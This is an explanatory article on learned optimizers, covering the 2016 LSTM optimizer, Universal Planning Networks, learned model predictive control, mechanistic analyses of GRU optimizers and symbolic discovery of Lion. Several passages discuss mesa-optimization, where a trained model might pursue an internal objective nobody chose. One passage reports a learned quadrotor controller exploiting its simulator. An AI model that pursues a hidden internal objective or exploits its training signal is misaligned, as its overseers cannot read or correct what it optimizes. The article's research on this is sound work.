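# Learned optimizers and whether they make a model's objective harder to inspect

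## What a learned optimizer is, and the different things "its objective" can mean

A learned optimizer is a procedure, itself produced by training, for adjusting a machine learning model. Most models are trained with procedures that people wrote by hand. An engineer picks a function, called a loss, that is high when the model does badly and low when it does well. The engineer then runs an optimizer, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a little at a time to reduce the loss. The best-known optimizers can be written in a few lines of algebra. A learned optimizer replaces that algebra with a small neural network.

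People replace a handwritten optimizer with a trained network because a rule fitted to one kind of problem may solve it faster than a general one. Anyone can see which function a handwritten optimizer reduces, because that function appears in the formula, but a trained network has only a few thousand weights to inspect. People disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that the objective is still visible, since a person supplies the loss. Others point out that a trained update need not reduce any function. A third group worries that a network that optimizes internally could end up with an objective nobody chose, and a fourth would have designers write the objective into the model so that it can't get lost. Much of the disagreement arises because these groups use "objective" to mean different things.

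### Gradient descent, recurrent networks and the Jacobian

Write θ for the list of a model's parameters and f(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇f(θ) is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which f rises when the matching parameter alone goes up. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient and repeats:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇f(θ(t))

Here α is the step size. Suppose f(θ) = (θ − 3)², with θ starting at 0 and α = 0.1. The gradient is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. For a smooth f and a small enough step, each update lowers f, the same function that appears in the formula, by about α times the squared length of the gradient. Popular optimizers such as Adam add running averages of past gradients and rescale the step for each parameter, but they are still short formulas that a person can study.

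An ordinary neural network turns an input into an output and retains nothing. A recurrent network runs repeatedly and passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each run to the next, so its output can depend on everything it has received so far. The network m computes (output, h(t+1)) = m(input, h(t), φ), where h is the hidden state and the weights φ stay the same at every step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common version in which trained gates control how much of the state carries over. Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by treating the repeated runs as one long computation and calculating derivatives backward through it.

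The Jacobian of a function F can be used to test whether F is the gradient of some single-valued function E. If F takes n numbers and returns n numbers, its Jacobian is the table whose entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes with input j. If F is the gradient of E, each entry is a second derivative of E, and since the order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, the table is symmetric about its diagonal. Conversely, if F is smooth and defined on the whole space, and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, then such an E exists. For example, F(x, y) = (2x + y, x + 2y) passes the test, with E = x² + xy + y². F(x, y) = (−y, x) fails because its off-diagonal entries are −1 and 1. Paths that follow this F circle the origin, and no quantity can keep falling along a path that returns to its start. Gradient descent always passes the test because its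 steps are computed from the gradient of a loss, but nothing in a neural network's structure guarantees that its output will.

### The optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues

Modern work on learned optimizers starts with Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They trace the idea to work on learned update rules by Yoshua Bengio and others from 1990 and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's networks that modify their own weights. In 2001, two overlapping teams, with Steven Younger and Sepp Hochreiter as lead authors, fed the gradients of one network into a second network that did the learning. The 2016 paper contributed a design small enough to train networks with tens of thousands of parameters.

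Andrychowicz and colleagues base part of their case for learned optimizers on the "no free lunch" theorems for combinatorial optimization, which imply that no algorithm beats random search on average over all problems. If so, an optimizer can do better only by specializing in a class of problems. Researchers had always done this by analysing the class and designing a rule to suit it. Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed to specify the class by examples and let training find the rule.

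Their update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t), with (g(t), h(t+1)) = m(∇f(θ(t)), h(t), φ)

where m is a recurrent network with weights φ. They call the model under adjustment the optimizee. Two details of the formula are easy to pass over. The network receives the gradient of f but never the value of f. And the minus sign has gone: going downhill is no longer part of the formula, and φ has to acquire it in training.

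The 2016 design applies a single small LSTM to each parameter of the optimizee separately, because a recurrent network that took in all the parameters at once would be enormous. The LSTM has two layers of 20 units each, or around five thousand weights in total. It uses the same weights φ for every parameter but keeps a separate hidden state for each. Its input for each parameter is that parameter's entry of the gradient, represented as a sign and a rescaled logarithm of its size because gradients in different layers can differ by orders of magnitude. The order in which the parameters are listed does not affect the result, as with Adam.

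Training φ requires a score for optimizers, and this score is the meta-objective. The natural choice is the loss that the optimizee ends up with, averaged over a distribution of problems:

L(φ) = E_f [ f(θ_final) ]

Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote this down and then trained on something else. If only the last step counts, the earlier steps of a run supply no training signal of their own, and backpropagation through time becomes inefficient. So they used a weighted sum of losses along the run,

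L(φ) = E_f [ Σ w(t) f(θ(t)) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

and set every weight w(t) to 1. They acknowledge that this changes the objective. A rule scored on the sum gains from an early drop in the loss, even at some expense to the final value, and a rule scored on the final value has no such incentive.

The team made a further approximation when computing the derivative of L with respect to φ. The parameters θ(t) result from earlier updates, so they depend on φ, and so does the gradient ∇f(θ(t)) that goes into the network at step t. By the chain rule, the derivative of this gradient with respect to φ is the matrix of second derivatives of f multiplied by ∂θ(t)/∂φ. Because second derivatives take a lot of computation, the team set this term to zero, treating the incoming gradients as if they did not depend on the optimizer. They also split each 100-step run into stretches of 20 steps for training.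 From the optimizers this process produced, they kept the one with the best final loss on validation problems.

Even this one paper has a stated meta-objective (the final loss), a trained one (the sum over short stretches, with an inexact derivative) and a criterion for selection (the final loss again). None of them is hidden, but a full answer to what the 2016 optimizer "was trained to do" has several parts.

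The experiments compared the trained LSTM with plain stochastic gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated gradient, each with a tuned learning rate. The simplest task was to minimize f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², where W is a random 10-by-10 matrix and y is a random vector of length 10. The LSTM did much better than all the handwritten rules on new problems of this kind. The next task was to train a small network with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions) to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The LSTM had learned on runs of 100 steps. It beat the baselines over that length and stayed ahead when a run continued to 200 steps.

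Then they changed the digit network. The trained rule still performed best with 40 hidden units instead of 20, or with two hidden layers instead of one. It failed with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Yet the task had hardly changed. The digits and the cross-entropy loss were the same, and the rule received the gradients in the same way. Gradient descent with a small enough step would have lowered the loss with either sigmoid or ReLU units. The trained rule had learned how gradients behave in sigmoid networks, and what it learned did not carry over to ReLU networks.

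On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the optimizee had three convolutional layers and a fully connected one. A single shared LSTM was no longer enough, so the optimizer used two, one for each kind of layer. This pair learned faster than the baselines. On subsets of two or five classes, a version trained only on the other classes did almost as well. In the last experiment, the optimizer redrew an image in the style of a painting, treating the image's pixels as the parameters. An optimizer trained on one style and images with 12,288 pixel values also worked with a new style and images with 49,152 values.

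In an appendix, the team tries to examine how the rule works, and the results bear more directly on inspection than the learning curves do. "Visualizing optimizers is inherently difficult," they write, because each update depends on the whole run so far. They followed single pixels through a run and plotted the update the LSTM would make for each possible value of the current gradient, holding the history constant. Often the curve resembled Adam's, stepping from one level to another. At some moments the step was reversed, so a larger gradient produced a larger update, where gradient descent would produce a more negative one. The run as a whole still lowered the loss, but a reader could not have identified the function being minimized from one of those plots alone.

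*Learning to Optimize* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey and benchmark, calls the scalability and generalizability of the 2016 method "underwhelming". In the survey's tests, the method's loss soon diverged when it ran for many more steps than it had trained on, so its success at 200 MNIST steps is limited evidence about longer runs. The survey also warns that an optimizer trained on a narrow set of problems can "overfit" to them and find shortcuts that classical methods do not take. The support for a rule learned from scratch is generally its record on a sample of problems, rather than a theorem about a class of functions, as with a classical method. Later designs perform much better. *Celo2* (2026) outperforms VeLO, the previous leader, and works on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Its successor, in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), beats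 well-tuned AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, on every task tested, though the handwritten optimizer Muon still reached the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters.

### Outside the model and inside it

All these optimizers work outside the model and run only while the optimizee is being trained. An update rule can also sit inside a model and run each time the model answers. It then changes a plan, a draft answer or a set of temporary weights, but not the model's permanent parameters. This repeated updating during a single answer is called an inner loop.

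Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, describe both learned optimizers and in-context learning with the expression f(x, g(D)). The function g turns the data D about a task into a summary, and f uses the summary to answer a query x. In a learned optimizer, g is trained, f has a fixed form, and the summary is a set of ordinary weights. When a language model instead learns a task in context, from examples in its prompt, g only passes the examples along, and all the adaptation happens within the trained f. Mittal and colleagues note that it is hard in this case to tell which activations hold information about the task and which belong to the prediction. They add that the split between g and f is partly a convention, since any computation in g could be moved into f. Computation in f cannot always be moved into g, because g has no access to the query.

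The optimizer's location makes a large difference to how easily its objective can be inspected. With an outside optimizer, researchers can pause training at any step, evaluate f, and see whether it has fallen. The same check works on an inner loop only if its designers wrote down a function for it to lower.

Universal Planning Networks are a case where they did. Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, wanted robots that could act on a picture of a goal. Their system receives an image of the present scene and an image of the desired one. A trained encoder turns each image into a vector of 128 numbers. A trained dynamics model predicts how the vector for the present scene will change under a given sequence of actions. The plan, written a, starts as random numbers, and the system then improves it by gradient descent on

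D(a) = ‖ x_predicted(a) − x_goal ‖²

a(i+1) = a(i) − α ∇D(a(i))

where x_predicted(a) is the vector that the dynamics model expects at the end of the plan. In practice they replaced the square with a Huber loss, which grows more gently for large errors, and ran 40 updates per plan.

The parameters of the encoder and the dynamics model are trained to minimize an outer loss, not D. The outer loss compares the finished plan with what an expert did in the same situation, and its derivatives are propagated back through all 40 planning steps. So a person wrote the formula for D, but training determined what D measures. The results suggest that it came to measure something sensible. In a task where a jointed arm had to reach a target among obstacles, D was large for points that were close in space but hard to reach because of the obstacles.

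Two experiments tested whether D works as an objective outside the exact procedure that produced it. In the first, with 20,000 demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 38.1 percent of trials after 40 planning steps and 64.44 percent after 160, though training had used only 40. The expert succeeded in 73.12 percent. If the network had only learned to pass through the expert's actions at step 40, continuing to step 160 should have spoiled the plan. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the "learned planning objective is well defined", which seems fair. In the second experiment, they used the distance without the planner, as a reward for a separate reinforcement learning agent. That agent succeeded about 70 percent of the time on a reaching task and outperformed the expert. A distance learned from a simple point robot also worked for steering a simulated four-legged robot. For a humanoid, they had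 to add a reward for staying upright, because without it the robot leaned towards the side walls for balance instead of following the path.

Srinivas and colleagues attribute these successes to the planner's structure. The planner makes every plan by minimizing the distance, so the encoder has to provide a distance that is useful for planning. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) builds on the system and gives the same account of how it acquires its metric.

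### When a trained rule takes over the planning step

Now put a recurrent network of the 2016 kind in place of the gradient step:

a(i+1) = a(i) + u(i), with (u(i), h(i+1)) = m(∇D(a(i)), h(i), φ)

and train φ together with the encoder and the dynamics model on the same imitation loss. The program looks almost the same. D is still in the code, and one can still print its value at each step. Its role has changed, though. Before, D determined the direction of every update. Now its gradient is one input to a network, and the network's output can depend on that input in any way that leads to the expert's actions. A rule that reaches the right plan while D goes up scores exactly as well on the imitation loss as a rule that reaches it while D goes down.

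Replacing the gradient step with a trained rule also removes the explanation for why D is a good distance. With the gradient step, an encoder that put the minimum of D somewhere useless would produce useless plans, and the outer loss would correct it. A trained rule can compensate for a badly placed minimum, so the encoder is under less pressure to place it well. There would then be less reason to expect 160 steps to beat 40, and the divergence that Chen and colleagues saw in longer runs gives some reason to expect the opposite. Using D as a reward for another robot would be risky. Even with the gradient step, the outer loss alone did not keep D low. Srinivas and colleagues found that without the Huber loss, the planning error rose during training.

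A designer could go further and feed the network the encoded images and the current plan, without the gradient of D. D would then no longer be part of the system. If the updates still serve some criterion, that criterion is in φ and the hidden state and is not written explicitly in the code.

Srinivas and colleagues do not discuss such a replacement or how it would affect the meaning of the distance. The closest they come is a remark in an appendix that momentum-based updates like Adam could be worth exploring. Adam is a handwritten rule driven by the gradient of D, so the distance would still determine the updates. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the connection to learned optimizers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They observe that the optimization in a Universal Planning Network is "built-in", and that the 2016 work had shown recurrent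 networks can learn optimization algorithms. They argue that, with a sufficiently expressive model, a similar agent "could be entirely learned", including its internal optimization steps. They do not discuss what would happen to the distance in such an agent.

Roboticists have since made a comparable replacement in working systems, though with a different planner. In model predictive control, a robot simulates many candidate sequences of commands, scores each with a written cost, shifts its plan towards the cheap ones, carries out the first command and starts over. A standard version sets the new plan to

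μ_new = (1 − γ) μ_old + γ Σ wᵢ uᵢ

where the uᵢ are the sampled sequences and each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−Cᵢ/β), with Cᵢ the cost of sequence i and β a constant. This formula is a descent step on a function that one can write down, −log E[exp(−C/β)], so here too the update and its objective belong together.

In *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control*, Sacks and Boots (2022) kept the dynamics and the cost and replaced only the update with a network. The network takes the old plan and the list of costs C₁ to C_N and returns a new plan. They trained it to imitate a standard planner that used many more samples. They note that the controller was already a kind of recurrent network, with the previous plan as its memory and the step size γ as a gate, which is why a trained gated network is so easy to substitute for the update.

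The follow-up, *Deep Model Predictive Optimization* (Sacks, Rana and colleagues, 2023), moved further from the written cost. It used reinforcement learning to train the update for a small quadrotor, scoring it on how the craft flew rather than on the predicted cost of its plans. The network blends the standard formula with its own proposal and sets the proportions for each component of the plan. On zig-zag courses with sudden half-turns, the learned version with 256 samples beat the best standard controller, which used 4,096, by over 27 percent. On plain zig-zags, it flew with as few as 64 samples, while the standard controller kept crashing with 512 or fewer.

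One warning sign was that, until the team added a penalty on the commands, training exploited the simulator and produced aggressive manoeuvres that the real craft could hardly perform. The planning cost stayed in the program as an input. Sacks and colleagues report tracking errors and the total cost of flights, but not whether the learned updates lower the function that the standard formula descends. Whether they do makes little difference for flying a quadrotor, but it would matter to someone who wanted to cite the written cost as an account of what the controller is doing.

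### The senses of "objective"

The planning network contains two functions that could be called its objective, D and the imitation loss, and the trained replacement may add a criterion that nobody wrote. The terms below distinguish these candidates.

| Term | What it refers to | Who wrote it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given loss | The function a person hands to an optimizer to be reduced | Whoever set the task | The training code |
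| Meta-objective | The score by which meta-training (the training of the optimizer itself) judges a learned optimizer | Whoever built the optimizer | The meta-training code |
| Potential | A single scalar function whose gradient, up to sign, equals the update at every point | Possibly nobody; it may not exist | The Jacobian of the update |
| Energy | A learned scalar function that a model lowers at run time to reach its answer | A person fixed its form, training its content | A named quantity inside the model |
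| Mesa-objective | The criterion that a trained model uses in a search of its own | No programmer | The weights and activations |
| Behavioural objective | The objective that outward behaviour appears to serve | An observer, after the fact | A record of what the system does |

The given loss and the meta-objective are easy to confuse because one often contains the other. In the MNIST experiment, the given loss is the digit network's cross-entropy, and the meta-objective is the sum of that cross-entropy's values along a run. The two differ more in the scheme of Mittal and colleagues, where a learned optimizer works from a task's training data but is scored on separate validation data, so it never receives gradients of the function used to score it. The names also depend on which optimizer is being discussed. The imitation loss is the given loss for the Adam run that trains a Universal Planning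 Network, but it acts as a meta-objective for the planner inside the network, and Srinivas and colleagues call it that.

A potential is a mathematical property that an update may or may not have, whatever the designer intended, while an energy is a component the designer builds in. The distance D in the planning network is an energy. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (2022) has a simpler example. A network assigns a number to each pairing of a problem with a draft answer, and the system starts from a random draft and takes gradient steps to lower the number until it stops changing. An energy lowered by plain gradient steps is automatically a potential for those steps.

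Machine translation provides an example of the opposite case, an update computed without an energy. *Iterative Refinement in the Continuous Space for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compares two ways of refining a draft. In one, a network outputs a scalar and the system differentiates it to get the step. In the other, a network outputs the step's direction directly, which is faster because it avoids a round of backpropagation at each step. The direct method computes no scalar that could be inspected, and whether the update is the gradient of one depends on whether its Jacobian is symmetric. Applying this test to an update with a hidden state, like the 2016 LSTM, requires care because the same θ can lead to different steps depending on the history.

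The last two terms come from Hubinger and colleagues. A mesa-objective exists only if the trained model searches through possibilities and ranks them by some internally represented criterion. This condition concerns how the model works, so a learned optimizer does not meet it just by being good at lowering losses. Hubinger and colleagues set aside systems whose assigned task is optimization, as in the 2016 work, and reserve "mesa-optimizer" for models that come to optimize because it helps with some other task.

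*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover from what the system does. Arguably every object has a behavioural objective, even if it does no internal search. A bottle cap, for example, is perfectly optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for doing what a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else.

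## The view that the objective stays visible because people supply it

People who build learned optimizers generally assume that the objective stays visible and rarely argue for it. The assumption is understandable, because they write down the loss and the meta-objective, then spend the rest of their effort on how quickly the trained rule reduces the loss. For example, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) uses a meta-objective that divides the held-out loss after each update by the loss at the start of that stretch of updates, then adds up the ratios. Anyone can read that formula, object to it or replace it. On this view, training determines only how the rule reduces the loss.

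The networks' design gives the view some support. Each copy of the 2016 LSTM receives only one parameter's gradients, so it has little information that a goal could be about. The weights φ encode a mapping from a sequence of gradients to a sequence of steps, which researchers can analyze. The most thorough such analysis is *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020).

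### Four tasks and a small recurrent network

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. They used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and applied it to each parameter separately. For a parameter x with gradient g(k) at step k,

h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

where F is the GRU, h is its hidden state and w is a list of trained readout weights. Handwritten optimizers fit the same template. In momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients, h is a single number called the velocity, F(h, g) = βh + g, and w is minus the learning rate. A GRU has many more numbers in h and a much more flexible F.

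The simplest task was linear regression, ½‖Ax − b‖², with A and b drawn at random. The Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², is a standard test problem with two parameters and a curved valley that slows many optimizers. In the "two moons" task, the optimizee, a network of 8,577 parameters, had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The largest optimizee was a convolutional network of 82,250 parameters, trained on MNIST digits in batches of 100 images, which made this the only task with noisy gradients.

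The meta-objective was the average training loss over a run of 200 steps. The team backpropagated through all 200 steps because cutting a run into short stretches, as the 2016 team did, biases the derivative. For comparison, they tried 2,500 settings each of momentum, RMSProp and Adam on every task and picked the best by the same score. The learned optimizer had the best average score on all four tasks. On linear regression, momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run, and the learned optimizer scored better because its loss was lower early on.

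### Update functions and fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined what an optimizer does at a given moment by plotting its step against the gradient with the hidden state frozen, as Andrychowicz and colleagues had done in 2016. They call this curve the update function, Δx = w·F(h, g). They also plotted it for handwritten rules to help interpret the learned optimizers' curves. Gradient descent gives a straight line through the origin that slopes downward. Clipping caps the effect of large gradients, which flattens the two ends. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down, depending on the velocity. RMSProp divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones, which changes the steepness. The steepness at g = 0 is the effective learning rate.

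These curves also help show whether a rule lowers its given loss. For small steps, the loss changes by about Σ gᵢΔxᵢ, summed over the parameters. If each Δxᵢ has the opposite sign to gᵢ, no term is positive and the loss falls. A rule can therefore have a bent or flattened curve and still descend the given loss. This condition fails only where a curve gives Δxᵢ the same sign as gᵢ for gradients that actually occur, as can happen when momentum has shifted the curve.

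An update function describes the optimizer at one hidden state, but the hidden state keeps changing. To study the changes, the team looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that F maps to themselves when the gradient is held at a chosen value g*. They found approximate fixed points by searching for hidden states h that minimize ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖². A linear function approximates F well near a fixed point, and people can solve linear systems by hand.

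### Why the eigenvalues are momentum timescales

Take a fixed point h* for g* = 0. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to h at that point, and let b be the vector of derivatives with respect to g. (J is a Jacobian, but not the one in the test for a potential. It describes how one hidden state affects the next, so whether it is symmetric has no bearing on whether the update is a gradient.) Then

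h(k+1) ≈ h* + J(h(k) − h*) + b g(k)

For each eigenvalue β of J there is a left eigenvector u with uᵀJ = βuᵀ. Multiply the equation by uᵀ and write v = uᵀh, v* = uᵀh* and a = uᵀb. The matrix drops out:

v(k+1) = β v(k) + a g(k) + (1 − β) v*

Apart from the constant at the end, this is the momentum rule. Substituting the equation into itself shows that a gradient from j steps ago enters v with weight aβʲ. A gradient loses half its influence in about 7 steps with β = 0.9 and in about 69 with β = 0.99, so the eigenvalue determines how long a gradient affects v. If β is complex, its magnitude determines this duration, and v also oscillates. A GRU with N hidden units has N eigenvalues, so near a fixed point it behaves like N momentum rules running in parallel, with the readout adding up their velocities. Optimization researchers had already designed such a rule by hand, called aggregated momentum.

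The derivation is informative only if the hidden state spends time near a fixed point. For linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, the hidden states in all the test runs converged to a single fixed point, where one or two eigenvalues stood out. Moving the state along the corresponding direction shifted the update function up or down, as velocity does in ordinary momentum. The MNIST optimizer's states instead settled at different places along a line of fixed points, and several eigenvalues contributed.

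The clearest case is an optimizer from an early stage of meta-training on linear regression, when it performed exactly as well as momentum. A single eigenvalue dominated its dynamics, and that eigenvalue and its learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, which the team could also derive analytically. When they ran only that one direction of the dynamics, without the rest of the network, it reproduced the full optimizer almost exactly. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves, because it shows that the mechanism is sufficient. With more meta-training the optimizer overtook momentum, but the team did not rebuild any of these better versions from their parts.

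### The other mechanisms

All the optimizers had update functions that levelled off for large gradients, a soft form of clipping. How much this mattered depended on the task. On linear regression, most gradients fell in the straight part of the curve. On Rosenbrock, a small but real share fell in the flat part, which may let the rule take large steps along the valley without being thrown out of it when it reaches a steep wall. The MNIST curve bent back, which no standard method's does, so the largest gradients produced smaller steps than medium-sized ones. The bend appeared with several random seeds, and its benefit, if any, "remains a mystery" to the team.

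Two of the optimizers had learned a learning-rate schedule. Engineers usually vary the learning rate by step number, which the GRU does not receive. Instead, the GRU's state starts away from the fixed point and drifts towards it even when every gradient is zero. Because the drift is at right angles to the readout weights w, it does not change the parameter, only the steepness of the update function. For linear regression and MNIST, the effective learning rate rose and then fell, much like a hand-programmed warm-up and decay. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule.

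The team regards the next mechanism, which lowers the learning rate after several large gradients in a row, as new. They repeated the search for fixed points with the gradient held at various values other than zero. Each value had its own fixed point, and together the points formed an S-shaped curve, with large negative gradients at one end and large positive ones at the other. Several large gradients in a row pull the hidden state towards an end of the curve, where the update function is shallower and the learning rate is therefore lower. As the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the learning rate rises again. RMSProp achieves a similar effect by division. The lowest learning rates along the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum. The team attributes this to momentum having only one rate, which has to be safe even for the largest gradient in the run, whereas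 the learned rule can raise its rate when it is safe to.

The last finding concerns only the MNIST optimizer, which gave biases much lower learning rates than weights and, within each type, gave later layers higher rates than earlier ones. The GRU receives no label identifying a parameter's layer. The gradients may provide the cue, since biases in the later layers had much larger gradients on average than the weights. The team stresses that this is a correlation and that the network may be responding to something else that varies with depth. Rescaling one layer's gradients and checking whether its learning rate changes would help test this.

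None of the listed mechanisms looks like a rival goal. Momentum, clipping, schedules and adaptive rates are all ways of descending faster or more safely, and people had already invented most of them. This is good evidence for the view, but it is limited because the largest optimizee had only 82,250 parameters and the runs lasted only 200 steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also say they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together.

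Later work suggests that the list leaves something out. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, studied the path of the optimizee's parameters instead of the optimizer's hidden state. Suppose someone doubles the incoming weights w₁ and the bias b of a ReLU unit and halves its outgoing weights w₂. The network still computes the same function, so its loss L doesn't change. The gradient must then be at right angles to this direction of change:

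⟨∇L(w₁), w₁⟩ + ⟨∇L(b), b⟩ − ⟨∇L(w₂), w₂⟩ = 0

where ∇L(w₁) is the part of the gradient that belongs to w₁, and so on. A plain gradient step satisfies the same equation. The learned optimizers violated it, mostly by more than stochastic gradient descent or Adam did, and the violations were largest at the start, when the loss was falling fastest. Sobotka and colleagues then added a penalty for such violations to the meta-objective, and the resulting optimizers were much slower.

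So part of the learned rule's speed seems to depend on movement in directions where the loss is locally flat, which the descriptions of the five mechanisms don't include. Some of the mechanisms could still cause this movement, because clipping each parameter separately or giving parameters different rates would also violate the equation, as Adam does. The penalty is an intervention, but it may have slowed the optimizers in other ways, and the training networks had only one hidden layer of 20 units.

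### Replacing the network with a formula

If a network's behaviour fits a short formula, the formula can replace the network. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) call this symbolic distillation in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*. They train an optimizer network in the usual way, run it on some problems, and record its input gradients and output steps. A genetic algorithm then evolves formulas that map the last 20 gradients to the next step, using operations such as addition, powers and tanh, and keeps those that are accurate and short.

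From an LSTM of the 2016 design, trained on MNIST, they obtained

Δx(t) = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) · ( erfc( sinh(g(t)) + Σ cᵢ tanh(g(t−i)) ) − 1 )

where the sum runs over the last 20 gradients and the cᵢ are constants. It is easier to read than it looks. The exponential is a decaying step size, which falls to about 1 percent of its starting value by step 100. The sum is a form of momentum, with tanh limiting the effect of any one gradient. Since erfc(z) − 1 equals −erf(z), the last factor is an S-shaped function with a minus sign in front, so the step opposes the accumulated gradient and never exceeds a fixed size. The minus sign that disappeared from the 2016 update formula is visible again. Momentum, clipping and a schedule are the same ingredients that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found by a different route.

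Such a formula is more trustworthy the better it fits. Zheng and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the network's steps that the formula accounts for. On two small test problems, R² was only 0.46 and 0.54 for the 2016 design, so the formula missed about half of the variation. It was 0.93 and 0.94 for a later design that receives Adam-style running averages as inputs. A low R² does not prove that a rule is complicated, though. Adam is a few lines long, but R² for it was only 0.25 and 0.31 on the same two problems. The method had earlier reached 0.89 for Adam in a separate check on a larger network.

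The formulas for the 2016 design also changed with the training problem. After training on one problem, the formula resembled Adam. After another, it was close to gradient descent with an extra term for when the last two gradients agree. Zheng and colleagues used three of these formulas to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, and got accuracies of 13.4, 70.0 and 83.2 percent, where guessing gives 10. A smaller optimizer network with richer inputs produced a formula of the same shape every time, with accuracies between 91.3 and 94.4 percent. When its constants were retuned on ResNet-50, the formula reached 95.4 percent, against 95.31 for the best setting of stochastic gradient descent. In that design, handwritten averages serve as the memory and the trained part is close to a weighted sum, so much of what makes the rule readable was there before training.

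Researchers have also distilled learned algorithms in other fields, sometimes by hand. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites one such case, in which a team turned a black-box rule for training agents into a written one. The paper treats when to distill as an open question and asks whether distillation also helps a learned algorithm work on new problems.

### Searching for a formula directly

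*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for an optimizer among short programs instead of neural networks, partly because programs are easier to analyse. Each program takes the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables, and returns an update. The search started with copies of AdamW, and an evolutionary algorithm inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time, choosing from 45 mathematical functions. As with learned optimizers, people specified how to score each program, in this case by the validation performance of a small model trained with it in at most 20 minutes on one chip.

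Good programs are rare, and a random search through two million programs found none as good as AdamW. The evolutionary search used about 3,000 chip-days in total. Many runs "meta-overfitted", meaning their programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best candidates on a series of ever larger tasks and dropped those that fell behind.

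The winning program still contained debris, including an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a clipping step. The cosine's result was overwritten before anything used it, and removing the other two did no harm. Three lines together divided m by √(m·m), which is just the sign of m. Two lines that mixed the gradient g into a memory v turned out to be one. With rounded constants, the program computed m = 0.1g + 0.9v and then set v to −0.1g + 1.1m, which works out to 0.01g + 0.99v. What remained is the optimizer Lion:

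c = 0.9 m + 0.1 g

θ ← θ − η ( sign(c) + λθ )

m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 g

Here η is the learning rate, and λθ is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down.

The optimizer Lion raised the accuracy of an image model on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points over AdamW and cut the computation for pretraining on a larger image collection by up to five times. Google has used it in search advertising. Its advantage shrinks with small batches or heavy data augmentation, and it made no difference to perplexity in the largest language-model runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists readability as a main attraction of Lion but warns that rules discovered on small tasks need careful checking at full scale.

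*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, this time combined with Adam's adaptive terms, although its training runs lasted only 500 steps. *OPTScientist* (2026) has AI agents write optimizers in a restricted language that requires a declared type for every variable and operation. It restricts the language because free-form code search tends to produce programs that are invalid or hard to audit.

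### Learned optimizers with less left to explain

The networks themselves have also become easier to interpret, because their designers now leave less to training. The optimizer of Choi and colleagues stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time, S₁, S₂ and so on, and its update is

Δθ = −s ( a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + … )

A network of about 37,000 parameters sets the weights aᵢ, which are never negative and add up to 1, and a scale s between 0 and 2. Whatever the network computes internally, each step for a group of parameters can only go against a weighted average of gradients that the run has already produced. The loss can still rise, because an old gradient may no longer point uphill.

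This form makes interventions easy. While training a small image network, Choi and colleagues replaced the chosen weights with equal ones after 5 or 15 updates and kept the scale unchanged. This raised the area under the training loss curve up to update 200 by 16.4 and 17.0 percent, respectively. On a vision transformer with the scale fixed at 1, all three runs with the learned weights finished, while all three with equal weights diverged. These results are causal evidence that the choice of weights matters, which the per-layer finding on MNIST lacked. They don't explain why the network produces one set of weights over another. The readable form doesn't consistently worsen performance. The optimizer beat tuned versions of Adam and AdamW on average across nine graph problems but lost to both on the vision transformer.

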